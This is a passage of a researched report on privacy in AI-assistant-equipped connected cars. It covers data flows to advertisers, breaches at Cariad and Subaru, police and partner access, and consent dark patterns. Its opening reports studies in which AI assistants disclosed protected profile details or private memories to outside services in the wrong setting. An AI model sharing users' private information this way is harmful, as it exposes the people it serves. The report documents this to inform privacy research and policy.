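Assistants may also share too much with the outside services they use. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found protected profile details in models' requests to such services in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, though they ran only 120 sessions and deliberately pressured the models. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training to make a model more helpful can also make it more likely to share private memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

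All of these tests used text and invented people, and none took place in a car. Several of the models tested already have successors. The results are good evidence that assistants with memory can disclose information in the wrong setting, but they do not show how often this happens in any car on the road.

### How others could use the result

An assistant could time offers to a driver's mood. Agrawal's proposed assistant would suggest a stop when the driver's vital signs indicate that she is tired. This could help her, but if a coffee chain had paid for the suggestion, it would be an advertisement aimed at someone whose judgment may be impaired. She would also find it hard to compare alternatives, because she is driving and has heard only one. Zaman and Garimella describe conversational AI services as moving towards advertising and sponsored placements, so there is a commercial incentive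 to sell such suggestions.

Advertisers could find mood detection useful for timing offers even if it were not very accurate, because a badly timed offer costs them almost nothing. Mercedes-Benz's watch feature, already on sale, can adapt a recommendation to a driver's physical state, but it recommends lighting and massage settings, not purchases. None of the carmaker documents discussed so far describes using a driver's mood to sell things.

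Personal pricing may not need emotion inference. A car's range, its route and the driver's calendar could show that she has 12 miles of charge left and a meeting in 40 minutes. A charging company with that information could guess that she would pay more than usual. This is technically feasible, but the assistant or carmaker would have to share this information with the seller or set the price itself. The products examined here provide no documented example.

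Insurance is different because insurers already use driving data. The woman who told Li and colleagues that she was comfortable with this said her insurer used the data to set her premium. GM's settlement with the states also concerned alleged past sales of drivers' data. The evidence here suggests that car insurers could add heart rate, sleep or inferred mood, but doesn't show that any have. Fatigue causes crashes, so an insurer might have a legitimate interest in it. But a price based on poor sleep could penalise a new parent or someone with a chronic illness who drives carefully or stays at home when tired.

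Safety alerts can already reveal information about a driver to passengers. One driver complained to Li and colleagues that the alerts "go to everyone, not just me", and that passengers judged him without knowing what was happening on the road. An assistant with access to more data could reveal more, for example by suggesting a regular Saturday-night destination while a driver's husband is in the car.

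| Possible use | Already observed | Feasible, but not documented here |
|---|---|---|
| Offers timed to mood | Comfort settings recommended partly from watch data | Paid suggestions when a driver seems tired or upset |
| Personal pricing | No example | A higher charging price for a driver with little range or time |
| Insurance | Premiums based on driving data | Premiums based on heart rate, sleep or inferred mood |
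| Disclosure to passengers | Safety alerts that everyone in the car hears | Spoken references to health, relationships or past trips |

Employers and other members of a household could also learn private details from the combined data. One person Li and colleagues interviewed drives a company car between worksites and makes personal calls in it at lunch, and she would not want her employer to know about those calls. Another worried that a roommate who shared her car might get access to its recordings. Neither knew of an actual disclosure.

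### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured what a car on sale would reveal about a person if its telemetry were combined with their location history, wearable data and inferred emotions. There may be no public study of this kind. Researchers would need drivers' permission to combine all the data, access to carmakers' records, and a way to check whether each inference was correct. The University of Michigan-Dearborn prototype collected data from a vehicle, a phone and a watch, but it was not an assistant sold by a carmaker.

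The separate results cannot simply be combined to fill the gap, because they come from different people, tasks and models. It is also unclear how much the clues from a real car overlap, and in the health example, changing only the assumed overlap lowered the answer from 71% to 51%. There has been fairly little research on the subject. *Position* (2025), a review of privacy research on language models, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with inferring people's attributes from indirect clues.

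## Where the data go after collection

A connected car has to send out some data to be useful. For example, automatic crash notification, which the US carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, lists as a benefit, works only if the car transmits its position. But the same data can reach advertisers, hackers, a carmaker's own staff, the police or an estranged husband. Nearly every documented case involves location, while almost none involve conversations with an assistant, watch readings or inferred moods, though that may be partly because the assistants are so new.

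### How researchers traced the traffic

Earlier research on smart home devices found that some sent personal information to advertisers and data brokers. Gillespie and Wilson (2024), of Northeastern University, expected cars to do the same. In September 2026, a Northeastern team and Consumer Reports published *Automatic Transmission*, a peer-reviewed paper on the largest test so far, covering 21 vehicles from model years 2022 to 2025 and 30 companion apps. The team recorded which companies the cars and phone apps contacted, whereas Gözübüyük and colleagues had mostly shown which data a car's apps could read.

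A modern car normally sends data over its own mobile connection, which outsiders cannot easily record. *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026) describes how researchers worked around this at Consumer Reports' test centre in Connecticut. They put one car at a time in a Faraday tent, which blocks radio signals, and connected the car to a Wi-Fi access point that logged all its outgoing traffic. Many of the cars were electric, because running a combustion engine in a closed tent would have been dangerous.

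The team also collected data while driving at moderate speeds and while imitating reckless driving by accelerating hard, braking suddenly and swerving. They logged in to each app and used every function they could, such as locating the car or opening the boot. They accepted every prompt, reasoning that an owner who wanted all of the car's features would do the same. Their results therefore describe an owner who agrees to everything. A driver who refuses some requests may send less data, but some screens don't allow refusal. In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026) found examples where "Accept" was the only button.

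Much of the traffic was encrypted, so the log is better evidence of who received data than of what they received. The Wi-Fi log would also omit anything a car sent over its mobile connection while outside the tent.

### What the cars and apps sent

*New Cars Are Spying On You* (Clark, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one third party over Wi-Fi. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because third parties include map and music services, and a car may contact Amazon only because its maker rents servers there.

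The Cadillac Lyriq, Chevrolet Blazer, Lucid Air, Tesla Model 3 and Tesla Cybertruck contacted the most advertising and analytics companies. The Mercedes-Benz EQS, Range Rover and Buick Envista sent no advertising or tracking traffic, though they did contact other outside domains. Walford concludes that advertising and tracking traffic is a design choice and that a connected car can work without it. GM makes both the Lyriq and the Envista, which supports this conclusion.

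The apps were worse, with 28 of the 30 sending data to at least one advertising or analytics company and seven sending information that could identify the owner. Those seven (HondaLink, MyNissan, the Lincoln app and GM's apps for Cadillac, Chevrolet, Buick and GMC) all shared VINs together with either an email address or location data. The researchers considered a VIN paired with an email address or a name their most worrying finding, because an advertising company could use the pair to match a car and its driver to an existing consumer profile.

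Clark reports that using the companion app with a car roughly doubled the car's exposure to advertising and tracking companies on average, and that some apps added more than 20 third-party contacts. Choosing a car that tested well is therefore not enough if its maker also wants the owner to install an app to unlock it. An Envista owner, for example, could drive a car that sends nothing to advertisers and still reveal her VIN through the myBuick app.

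The recipients included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap and Yahoo, and the analytics and marketing firms Adobe and ContentSquare. Several of the large companies both supply software to carmakers and run the auctions in which advertisers bid to reach particular kinds of people. Google, for example, supplies software to GM and runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. The traffic study does not show that Google chose advertisements based on anything a driver told Gemini.

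The identifying data reported in published accounts of the study are names, email addresses, phone numbers, VINs and precise locations. None of the accounts mentions voice recordings, assistant transcripts, heart rates or inferred emotions. Such data may still have left the cars, because encryption could have prevented the researchers from detecting them.

Some news reports misstate the main result, which Clark and James (2026), in *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies*, give as 19 of 21 vehicles contacting a third party. Smalley (2026), in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*, gives it as 19 of 21 "major auto manufacturers", but the 21 include at least three GM cars and two Teslas, so they cannot all be separate manufacturers. WRKO's *Cars feeding data to tech companies* (2026) states that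 every vehicle contacted a third party.

### What the carmakers replied

Consumer Reports shared the researchers' findings with the carmakers. Smalley reports that Honda then stopped sharing location data with third parties and told one of its analytics vendors to delete all the location data it had received. This improvement suggests that the HondaLink app had not needed to send locations to the vendor. An outside researcher cannot easily check whether the vendor deleted every copy or had already passed some on.

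Several companies said that links in their apps open outside web pages, where other firms can track visitors with cookies and pixels. If so, some of the sharing may result more from carelessness than from a plan to sell data. Either way, the outside firms receive the information, and drivers probably think they are still using their carmaker's app.

Many carmakers also said that their contracts bar some recipients from "independently using or selling" the data. Such contracts can prevent a great deal of harm, and not every recipient should be treated as a data broker. But the recipient still holds a copy that hackers could steal or a court could demand. The companies also pointed out that drivers opt in to the sharing. Consumer Reports answered that drivers often do not know what they are agreeing to.

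### Two failures of security

A carmaker's own systems can expose data it never meant to share, as two cases from late 2024 show. In December, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Cariad, the Volkswagen group's software company, had left data from the group's electric cars accessible online for months. The following month, *Hacking Subaru* (2025) described how the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah had gained access to an employee website for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service.

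| | Cariad | Subaru Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Cars within reach | About 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas | Starlink cars in the United States, Canada and Japan |
| Location data | Precise positions for about 460,000 cars | At least a year of history, accurate to about five metres |
| Other data | Owners' contact details in some cases; battery and charging data | Addresses, emergency contacts, partial card details, history of calls to customer support |
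| Control of the car | None | Lock, unlock, start and stop remotely |
| Assistant conversations, wearable data or emotion inferences | None reported | None reported |

A whistleblower alerted Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, to the Cariad exposure. The club found that anyone could download a copy of a program's working memory containing the access keys to Cariad's storage on Amazon's servers. Cariad fixed the problem soon after the club reported it, and said it had no evidence that anyone else had accessed the storage.

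Cariad also said that it stored the data under pseudonyms, and that the hackers had identified people only by getting past several safeguards and combining datasets. This is a weak defence, because a capable intruder would do the same. Der Spiegel's reporters could follow the cars of two German politicians. The data also covered electric patrol cars belonging to the Hamburg police.

The cars had recorded their location whenever the driver switched them off, and a list of such stops can reveal a home, a workplace or a clinic. Positions were accurate to about ten centimetres for Volkswagens and Seats, but only to about ten kilometres for Audis and Skodas. Cariad said it collected the data to improve batteries and charging software, which does not seem to require knowing which parking space a car was in. The less precise positions protected Audi and Skoda drivers even after the other safeguards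 had failed.

Curry and Shah got into Subaru's website by resetting an employee's password, which took little more than a valid email address. The site also required a second proof of identity, but that check ran in the browser, so they could remove it. They could then look up a customer by surname and postcode, phone number, email address or number plate. Curry tried it on his mother's car, with her permission, and found a year of her movements. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of the report in November 2024, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used it.

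General Motors may collect transcripts of drivers' conversations with an in-car assistant. If a carmaker displayed such transcripts on an employee website like Subaru's, one stolen password could expose what drivers had said as well as where they had been. No known car breach has involved such transcripts.

### What employees can see

Subaru employees could still look up drivers' locations after the company fixed its website. Subaru told Wired in January 2025 that trained staff could do so when their job required it, for example to help emergency services find a car after a crash. That is a good reason for some employees to have access to a car's current position, but it does not explain why they would need a year of past trips.

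The best-documented misuse by staff took place at Tesla. In *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Reuters, 2023), nine former employees said that groups of workers had shared customers' videos and pictures on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Some of the recordings showed crashes and road rage, and one showed a naked man approaching a car. The workers had access because Tesla employed people to label images used to train its driving software.

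Tesla told customers that camera recordings were anonymous and not linked to them or their cars. But seven former employees told Reuters that the software they used could show where a recording was made, which might reveal an owner's home. Reuters did not obtain any of the shared images and could not establish how widespread the sharing was or whether it had continued. The reported material came from cameras and included no assistant conversations, wearable data or emotion inferences.

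Outside cars, workers have listened to conversations with assistants. The Guardian reported in July 2019 that contractors checking the quality of Apple's Siri regularly heard private conversations, including medical details, that Siri had recorded by mistake. One contractor said the Apple Watch was among the most frequent sources of these recordings. Apple said that reviewers heard less than 1% of daily Siri activations and did not see users' Apple IDs. It later apologised and made the review of audio recordings opt-in.

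In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini apps, Google warned that human reviewers could read some conversations and that it could keep those for up to three years. The notice covered Gemini generally, so it does not show that anyone has read a conversation from a GM car. But in-car assistants can also mishear a wake phrase, and a company that wants to improve its assistant has the same reason to let people check its mistakes.

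### Police requests

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connected Car and Privacy* describes US carmakers' voluntary privacy principles, which require a warrant before a company gives location data to law enforcement. The principles make exceptions for emergencies and for "certain statutory authorities".

Many companies did not follow the stricter reading of that promise. In April 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that Toyota, Nissan, Subaru, Volkswagen, BMW, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz and Kia had said they would give location data to US agencies in response to a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. Volkswagen said it would do so only for periods of up to six days and required a warrant for longer ones. GM, Ford, Honda, Stellantis and Tesla said they required a warrant or court order. Only Tesla had a policy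 of telling customers about such demands.

The senators' findings show what companies were willing to do but not how many drivers were affected. Few carmakers publish regular counts of police requests. In 2023 the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation reviewed 25 car brands and found that more than half said they could share customers' data with the authorities on request.

Police access to these data can be useful. After a rented Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, Tesla gave investigators video from its charging stations, which helped them trace the driver's route from Colorado. Few people would object in that case, because the driver was dead and the investigation was urgent, but police could use the same kind of records to trace the route of someone driving to a protest.

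In a much older case, the FBI obtained court orders requiring the operator of an in-car assistance service to let agents listen to conversations in a suspect's car through its microphone. The operator complied at first and then challenged the orders. In 2003 a federal appeals court sided with the operator, mainly because the eavesdropping stopped the driver's emergency service from working. The court did not prohibit all eavesdropping through car microphones, and the operator of a newer system that could record and still answer emergency calls might not have the same defence.

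The FBI listened to people in a car that had no AI assistant. With today's systems, police could request stored transcripts without switching on a microphone. Fortune (2023) quotes Jen Caltrider, who led Mozilla's review, as saying that "people have all kinds of sensitive conversations" in cars. There is no well-documented case of police obtaining transcripts from an in-car AI assistant, watch readings through a driver's car, or an inference about a driver's emotions.

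Officers can also take data from the car itself. The US company Berla sells equipment that extracts contacts, call logs, messages and past locations from dashboard systems, including data copied from paired phones. A copy may therefore remain in the dashboard even after a driver has asked the carmaker to delete her online records.

### When the tracker is a partner

For someone leaving an abusive relationship, the most dangerous recipient of the car's data may be the person who set up its account. An abusive partner with the password to the companion app can see the car's location from anywhere, without technical skill or a hidden tracker.

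In the New York Times article *Your Car Is Tracking You. Abusive Partners May Be, Too* (2023), Kashmir Hill described a man who tracked his wife through her Mercedes' connected service. Christine Dowdall, who lived in Louisiana, had left him and driven away in the car. She had been making the payments, and a court had given her sole use of the car and a restraining order against him. But Mercedes would not cut off his access, because his name was on the title and the loan. She eventually paid a mechanic to disconnect the service, which also disabled the car's navigation and emergency button.

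Reuters reported a similar dispute in December 2023. A woman in San Francisco had asked Tesla to cut off her husband's access to their Model X. Tesla refused because he was a co-owner. She sued the company and lost.

There seems to be no reliable count of how often this abuse happens, and victims may not know that their partner is using the app to find them. Carmakers also face a real difficulty, because an abuser could pose as a victim to lock his partner out of her own car. But a court order should have settled that doubt for Mercedes. Deciding who may track a car by who owns it works far better for repossessions and thefts than for separations.

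Both cases involved location and remote controls, but not assistant conversations, wearable data or inferred emotions. A shared assistant could make the problem worse. If a driver asked for directions to a women's shelter and the car stored the request in a history that the account holder could read, he might learn her destination before she arrived. The assistant could also reveal it aloud by suggesting a return trip if he borrowed the car.

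### What companies hope to earn

Carmakers earn most of their money from drivers when they sell the car, and would like drivers to keep paying afterwards. GM told investors in 2021 that software and services could bring in $20 billion to $25 billion a year by 2030. In October 2025 it reported nearly $5 billion in deferred revenue (money customers had paid for services not yet delivered) from OnStar, its Super Cruise driver-assistance system and other software. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2021 that connected-car data could be worth $250 billion to $400 billion a year across the industry by 2030, including cost savings as well as sales.

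None of these figures separates assistants from other services, so they are weak evidence of what an assistant alone will earn. The forecasts are also several years old and were probably optimistic. They are better evidence of the companies' motives. An assistant that knows a driver well gives her a reason to renew a subscription, and it becomes more useful as it collects more about her.

Carmakers could also earn money from purchases made through the assistant. SoundHound, which supplies voice assistants to carmakers, showed a system at CES in January 2025 that lets drivers order takeaway food by talking to the car. It plans to charge merchants a fee and share it with the company whose product contains the assistant. A carmaker with such an agreement would earn more when the assistant recommended a participating restaurant. The service needs the driver's location, tastes and payment details,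 but not pulse readings or an estimate of mood.

A Ford patent application published in August 2024 describes a system that would use the car's location, speed and route to choose when and how to show advertisements, and could analyse occupants' conversations for clues about their destination. Ford said at the time that people should not treat patent applications as a guide to its plans. In November 2026 it promised not to sell information about how customers drive, but that promise alone would not rule out such a system, because a company can show targeted advertisements without selling the data behind them.

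A subscription should create less pressure to share data than advertising does, since the driver is paying. But a company can charge drivers and also sell their data. GM charged customers for OnStar while, according to the states, it was also selling their driving data.

There is also a small sign of a market for data about drivers' bodies. In *What Data Does My Car Collect About Me and Where Does It Go?*, the Mozilla Foundation examined vehicle data hubs, which gather data from several carmakers and offer it to other businesses in a common format. Some hubs advertised driver fatigue and heart rate among the types of data available. These listings show that the hubs are prepared to handle heart-rate data, but not that any carmaker has supplied it or that anyone has bought it.

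## How consent works in a car and where it fails

Carmakers defend much of their data sharing by saying that drivers opted in. A driver may have opted in at as many as seven places, from the dealer's desk to an update prompt years later. Each agreement usually covers one service or one kind of data, so she can accept them all without learning what an assistant could infer from the combined data.

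### Seven moments of consent

Consent often starts with the purchase. The Australian consumer group CHOICE investigated ten popular car brands in 2024 and found that seven collected or shared driver data. The companies that replied said all customers could opt out, but drivers were often opted in automatically when they bought the car or downloaded its app, and might not know it. One buyer in CHOICE's *Drive one of these car brands?* had not heard about the tracking features when he bought his car.

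The driver next sees the dashboard's set-up screens. MohajerAnsari and colleagues recorded one that displayed "Data Sharing is ON" without first requesting permission. The driver then sets up the companion app, which has its own account and privacy policy, and chooses on the phone whether the app may use location, contacts or the calendar.

Connecting a watch requires another agreement, as with the Mercedes-Benz comfort feature. The assistant also has separate terms, such as the opt-in for Gemini in GM's cars.

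The last moment for consent is a software update. Updates are bringing Gemini to cars bought as early as 2022, when dealers could not have explained what a language model would do with the data.

### Five agreements and one result

The example below is invented, but each agreement resembles something carmakers or their partners already offer.

| Agreement | What the driver wants | What she allows |
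|---|---|---|
| Connected services, at the dealership | Help after a crash | Collection of telemetry and location history |
| Companion app and phone permissions | Appointments on the car's map | Access to her calendar and contacts |
| Watch link | A seat massage when she is tense | Transfer of heart rate and sleep data |
| Assistant's terms | Spoken answers | Storage of conversations and use of "information from connected services" |
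| Updated terms, a year later | To keep using the assistant | "Personalised suggestions" based on that information |

The assistant could combine a driver's clinic stops, a calendar entry, poor sleep and remarks that suggest tiredness, and store the conclusion that she is probably ill. She agreed to the collection of each item, but no screen mentioned her health or that the assistant would combine the data.

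The two vague phrases in the last rows cause most of the problem. "Information from connected services" gives the assistant access to data she shared earlier for other reasons, and "personalised suggestions" could cover almost any inference. She may also have made these agreements with four different companies, none of which has to explain the whole arrangement.

There is no documented case of a carmaker combining data under all five agreements in this way. Mercedes-Benz comes closest with its watch feature, but it asks specifically about transferring data from the watch.

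### Testing each agreement

Meaningful consent should be informed, specific, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. European law includes versions of these conditions, and they are a reasonable test elsewhere. The ratings below are judgements about typical examples, not measurements.

| Moment | Informed | Specific | Freely given | As easy to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Poor | Poor | Poor if sharing starts automatically | Poor |
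| First-start screen | Poor | Poor | Poor if "Accept" is the only button | Mixed |
| Companion app | Poor | Poor | Mixed; refusing means losing remote functions | Mixed |
| Phone permission | Mixed; names the data but not every use | Good on data, poor on purpose | Good | Good |
| Watch link | Mixed | Fairly good | Good; the feature is optional | Unclear for data already sent |
| Assistant's terms | Mixed | Poor | Fairly good in GM's cars, where owners can return to the older assistant | Unclear for stored conversations |
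| Later update | Poor | Poor | Poor if refusal ends an existing service | Poor |

The phone permission and the watch link work best as consent because each covers a limited kind of data. But a driver could give good consent to both and still not know that an assistant would use her calendar to interpret her pulse. Improving each screen separately would therefore not solve the main problem, which is that drivers may not know how their data will be combined.

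Even trained people can miss how a consent screen steers their choices. MohajerAnsari and colleagues asked 26 researchers with backgrounds in interface design, privacy or car security to look for dark patterns in software copies of dashboard systems from Honda, Volvo, GM and Polestar. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices that may not be in their interests. Five of the 26 researchers found none.

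The reviewers made 65 observations of 17 types of dark pattern. The most common were options already switched on (13 observations) and screens with no real way to refuse (12). Honda's system accounted for 34 of the 65, but this does not show that it was the worst, because 18 people examined it and only two examined Polestar's, and several reviewers may have reported the same screen. The copies dated from April 2025 or earlier, though the team found no fundamental differences when it compared two of them with a real GMC and a real Honda.

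Specific consent fails when the stated purpose is too broad. *Driving Blind* (Kemp, 2024) analysed the privacy terms of popular car brands in Australia. According to Insurance Journal's (2024) account of the study, most brands said they would use connected-car data for undefined "marketing" or "research", and some said they would use it to predict a person's behaviour, all without requiring express consent. A driver who agrees to "research" cannot tell whether the company will use her data to test brakes or to train a model on her conversations.

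### Warnings that features will stop

A Honda screen in the audit warned that turning off data sharing would also disable automatic collision notification. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar complaint about GM's OnStar enrolment screens. Crash notification needs a connection, but a car could send its position after a crash and share no other data. Drivers can't choose that arrangement when a single switch controls both crash notification and all other data sharing.

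In 2023, Tesla told customers that opting out of vehicle data collection might lead to "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability", in a notice quoted by the Mozilla Foundation. Tesla said it would not be able to warn them of faults in real time. That may be true, but drivers cannot judge how likely the damage is, and few people would risk their car over a privacy setting. Smalley reports that Consumer Reports was still criticising such warnings in September 2026.

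Some conditions are easier to defend. Tesla owners who wanted Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that still needed supervision, had to allow the cabin camera. One driver interviewed for *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) called this "non-negotiable". A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road has an obvious purpose in such a system, but sending its recordings to Tesla would need a separate reason and a separate choice.

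The wording and layout of a bundled request also affect how much control people feel they have. MohajerAnsari and colleagues showed 100 people short recordings of dark patterns from GMC, Honda and Volvo systems. People who saw GMC's bundled request rated their sense of control at 4.97 on a seven-point scale, while those who saw Honda's rated it at 3.33. GMC's version may offer more control, or it may just feel less pushy. The researchers worry about the second possibility, because people are less likely to resist a design that does not make them suspicious.

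### Why withdrawal is harder

A driver who no longer wants the data in the example combined may have to change settings on the dashboard, in two apps, on her phone and on a website. She also has to know what each setting controls. The drivers Li and colleagues interviewed knew they could switch off some sensors in software, but many hesitated because they did not know what else would stop working. Several had trouble finding the controls. One bought a cover for the cabin camera, which has a more predictable effect than a software setting.

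Privacy4Cars, a company that sells privacy services to the car industry, tested how 49 brands handled privacy requests from Californians in 2025. It scored them on 12 good practices, such as asking for little extra information and making cookies as easy to reject as to accept. Vehicle Remarketing's *Privacy4Cars Study Reveals How 49 Auto Brands Handle Consumer Data Rights* reports that only five brands scored at least 3 out of 5. Tripwire's *Automotive privacy California UX benchmark could change everything* adds that just 11% met the cookie standard.

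These scores rate websites and request forms, so they are weak evidence about dashboards. Privacy4Cars also has a commercial interest in finding problems. The carmakers' trade group questioned its methods and said its criteria did not reflect compliance with California law, according to Car Dealership Guy's *Most car brands are stumbling on consumer privacy protections, study finds* (2025). Still, Honda and Acura raised their scores to 4.6 within six to eight weeks of a settlement with California's privacy regulator, so difficult forms are evidently not technically necessary. Location settings have also caused problems outside the car industry, as in the 2026 Irish decision against Google.

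### People who never saw the screen

The owner may be the only person in the car who has agreed to anything. In its 2023 review, the Mozilla Foundation found that Subaru treated passengers in connected cars as having consented by being inside. Nissan made owners promise to inform all users and occupants about its privacy terms. One policy Mozilla mentioned was 9,461 words long, which would take about an hour to read aloud at 150 words a minute.

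Owners often could not answer a passenger's questions. One man told Li and colleagues that a passenger he barely knew had noticed the cabin camera and asked, "Are you monitoring me?" He reassured the passenger without knowing whether the car was recording. Other people said they had ridden in cars full of sensors despite feeling uncomfortable, because their companions did not mind. Such a passenger has not really agreed, even if someone has told her about the camera.

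Children depend on adults to consent for them, but a mother who can consent for her own son has no obvious right to do so for his friend in the back seat. One participant in Li and colleagues' study was happy with a camera his sister used to watch her baby, because he understood why she needed it. That reasoning would not extend to an assistant that stores children's voices to recognise them later. Nvidia imagined a car that greets a girl on her birthday, but a parent would have to make a decision about her data before the car could recognise her.

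Borrowed cars give people a false sense of security. Several participants worried less when driving a relative's car because they trusted the relative with the data. But the carmaker may hold the data too, and the relative may have little control over what the carmaker does with them. In rental cars, one man often saw the names of earlier customers' phones in the Bluetooth list, sometimes including people's real names, and wondered what other data stayed in the car. Renters never see the car's sales documents, and the National Law Review points out that consent in those documents works especially badly when several people use the car.

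Shared use also makes it harder to give people their own data. *Investigating the Datafication of Your Car*, by Gillespie and Wilson, describes a report that Toyota supplied to the owner of a Subaru Solterra. Toyota said it had collected more data but would not release it because doing so might compromise the privacy of other people who had driven or ridden in the car. That concern is legitimate, but it means a company can collect a passenger's data on the owner's agreement and later cite the passenger's privacy when the owner asks for the data.

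When a car is resold, the seller may leave personal data in it, and the buyer may inherit settings she never chose. If data sharing is already on and the set-up screens do not reappear, she may drive for years under a previous owner's consent. A full reset at every sale, with sharing off until the new owner decides, would solve much of this, but it would not delete the copies held by the carmaker or the companies that supply the assistant.

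### What privacy policies can prove

In 2023, Mozilla's researchers spent more than 600 hours reviewing 25 car brands, and Toyota alone had 12 policy documents. All 25 brands failed Mozilla's standards. The companies behind 84% of the brands said they could share personal data, and those behind 76% said they could sell it. Only Renault and Dacia, both sold in Europe, gave all drivers the right to have their data deleted. Carmakers may have changed the wording of their policies since then.

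Mozilla's review found that Nissan's privacy policy listed "sexual activity" among the data it might collect, but did not show that any Nissan had recorded it. A policy states what a company permits itself to do. Lawyers may include categories that no sensor in the car can measure, and the policy can leave out things the company does. The review is therefore good evidence of how much freedom carmakers wanted, but weak evidence of what they actually do.

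More recently, Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues (2026), in *LADFA*, used language models to extract data flows from the policies of ten companion apps available in the EU or UK, recording who sends which data to whom and why. They found 348 flows in Honda's policy and four in Renault's. Renault's short policy used general terms such as "personal data" throughout, which gives customers fewer specifics to object to. A longer list of flows may mean that a company shares more data, or only that it describes its sharing more candidly.

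Outside companies received 76% of the data flows in the Lexus policy and 66% of those in Audi's. Kia's policy included voice recordings and Nissan's included medical data. Two of the researchers work for a Honda research institute, and the team's manual check used only Honda's policy. The three checkers agreed least about whether the software had correctly identified the purpose, the part that matters most for specific consent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the policies match what the companies do.

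By 2024, Gillespie and Wilson had obtained three reports by requesting data from carmakers. Hyundai's report on a Genesis GV60 included marketing information about the owner's income, ethnicity and religion, but lacked the general driving data they had expected from Hyundai's policy. Tesla's report contained pedal readings for every millisecond but no record of the car's location. Either the companies collected less than their policies allowed or they did not hand over everything, and three reports are not enough to determine which.

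### What drivers say about the trade

Li and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 34, most of them men, for an average of 100 minutes each. All had driven in both China and Canada. The researchers explained what various cabin sensors do, then asked participants to imagine using their own car, a rental and a ride-hailing service, as owners and as non-owners.

Participants generally welcomed sensors that improved safety or could settle a dispute. One ride-hailing driver had used an audio recording to defend himself against a passenger's complaint. Participants objected more when the data might be used for other purposes, and their views also depended on who else was in the car. A camera that seemed reasonable with a stranger in the back seat felt intrusive during a lunchtime nap. A single setting chosen at purchase cannot reflect all of these situations.

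Most participants were also unaware that body signals can reveal health conditions, and several worried less about these signals than about cameras. Some had subscribed to connected services without realising that insurers might obtain the data. A person can therefore freely press "Allow" on a watch prompt while being poorly informed about the risks.

Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 regular users of cars with driver-assistance systems in the United States, 12 of whom drove Teslas. Only three expressed specific privacy concerns about their cars. Most trusted the manufacturer, and ten thought data collection was necessary to improve the technology. Many compared the car with phones and websites that already tracked them. One driver noticed that he could stop sharing his location on his phone but not in his car, but this didn't worry him.

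Perry and Ammari see this as digital resignation, a state in which people want more control over their data but do not believe they can get it. That explanation fits drivers who said they had no choice better than it fits one who said the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far", and the researchers accept that some people may have made an informed choice. One participant obtained her Tesla data, which included every door opening and second-by-second speeds. The detail surprised her, but she struggled to say how it might harm her.

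Both studies are small, and neither sample represents drivers in general. Perry and Ammari's interviews also took place before generative AI spread to cars. If people accept having their speed recorded in exchange for better automated driving, that does not mean they accept an assistant that remembers what they say about their marriage.

### The opt-in argument

These interviews partly support the industry's case. Drivers want crash assistance, navigation and better automation, and some car owners told Li and colleagues that being able to opt in and withdraw at any time made them more comfortable with sharing. Banning all such sharing would take away services that people value.

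"Opt-in" can mean very different things. CHOICE found that drivers were opted in by default. Mozilla Foundation's *Your driving data for the price of a gumball* reports that GM told a US senator's staff it had shared location data from all drivers who activated their car's internet connection, including those who had not joined its Smart Driver programme. Activating the connection does not show that a driver wanted another company to know where the car goes.

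Another experiment by MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggests that drivers' trust depends partly on not noticing manipulative design. They asked 49 people to rate seven clips of car interfaces and seven of shopping websites, all containing dark patterns. At first, participants rated the cars more favourably on ten of eleven measures. After a short tutorial, only two clear differences remained. Participants still thought carmakers were more competent, but they also thought the car interfaces were more likely to make them share information by accident.

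The tutorial may have encouraged people to look for faults, and nobody checked whether its effect lasted or changed what they did in a real car. The effect is still a problem for the claim that drivers' existing choices show what they want. That claim holds reasonably well for a single, clearly described feature, but is much weaker for a combination that nobody has described to them.

### A better prompt for one combined use

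Suppose a carmaker wants its assistant to suggest rest breaks using a driver's watch. The watch's sleep data would be a better basis for this than its stress score. While the car is parked, the screen could show this:

> Use your watch to suggest breaks on long drives?
>
> The assistant will combine last night's sleep with your route and how long you have been driving. This happens in the car. We delete the result when you park and do not share it with anyone.
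>
> If you say no, navigation, drowsiness alerts and emergency calls will still work.
>
> This trip / Every trip / No
>
> You can stop this at any time by saying "Stop using my watch."

With this prompt, the company asks to combine the data for one stated purpose. The three buttons should be the same size, with none selected in advance. The driver loses only the new feature if she refuses, and she can withdraw her consent later with one sentence. If the company later wanted to add her calendar or estimate her mood, it would have to ask again. The suggestion itself should appear on the screen, and the assistant should not mention her sleep aloud, so that passengers do not learn she slept badly.

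Nobody has tested this wording on drivers. A prompt for every combination of data would also soon become tiring, since four data streams can form 11 combinations of two or more, even before counting the purposes each could serve. A carmaker would have to leave most combinations switched off and ask only about the few that offer a clear benefit. The driver would also have to trust the promise to delete her data, because she cannot see what the software does after she parks.

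## United States rules and enforcement

Drivers have little way of checking whether a carmaker keeps its promises about their data. General Motors told customers that it would not share their driving records with insurers without their consent, but according to the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia, it sold the records to companies that supplied insurers. The case led to a federal order and two settlements with states, and it is the best guide so far to how American law treats data from cars. It concerned routes and driving behaviour, and the law on pulse readings or guesses about a driver's mood is patchier and depends heavily on where the driver lives.

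### What GM collected and sold

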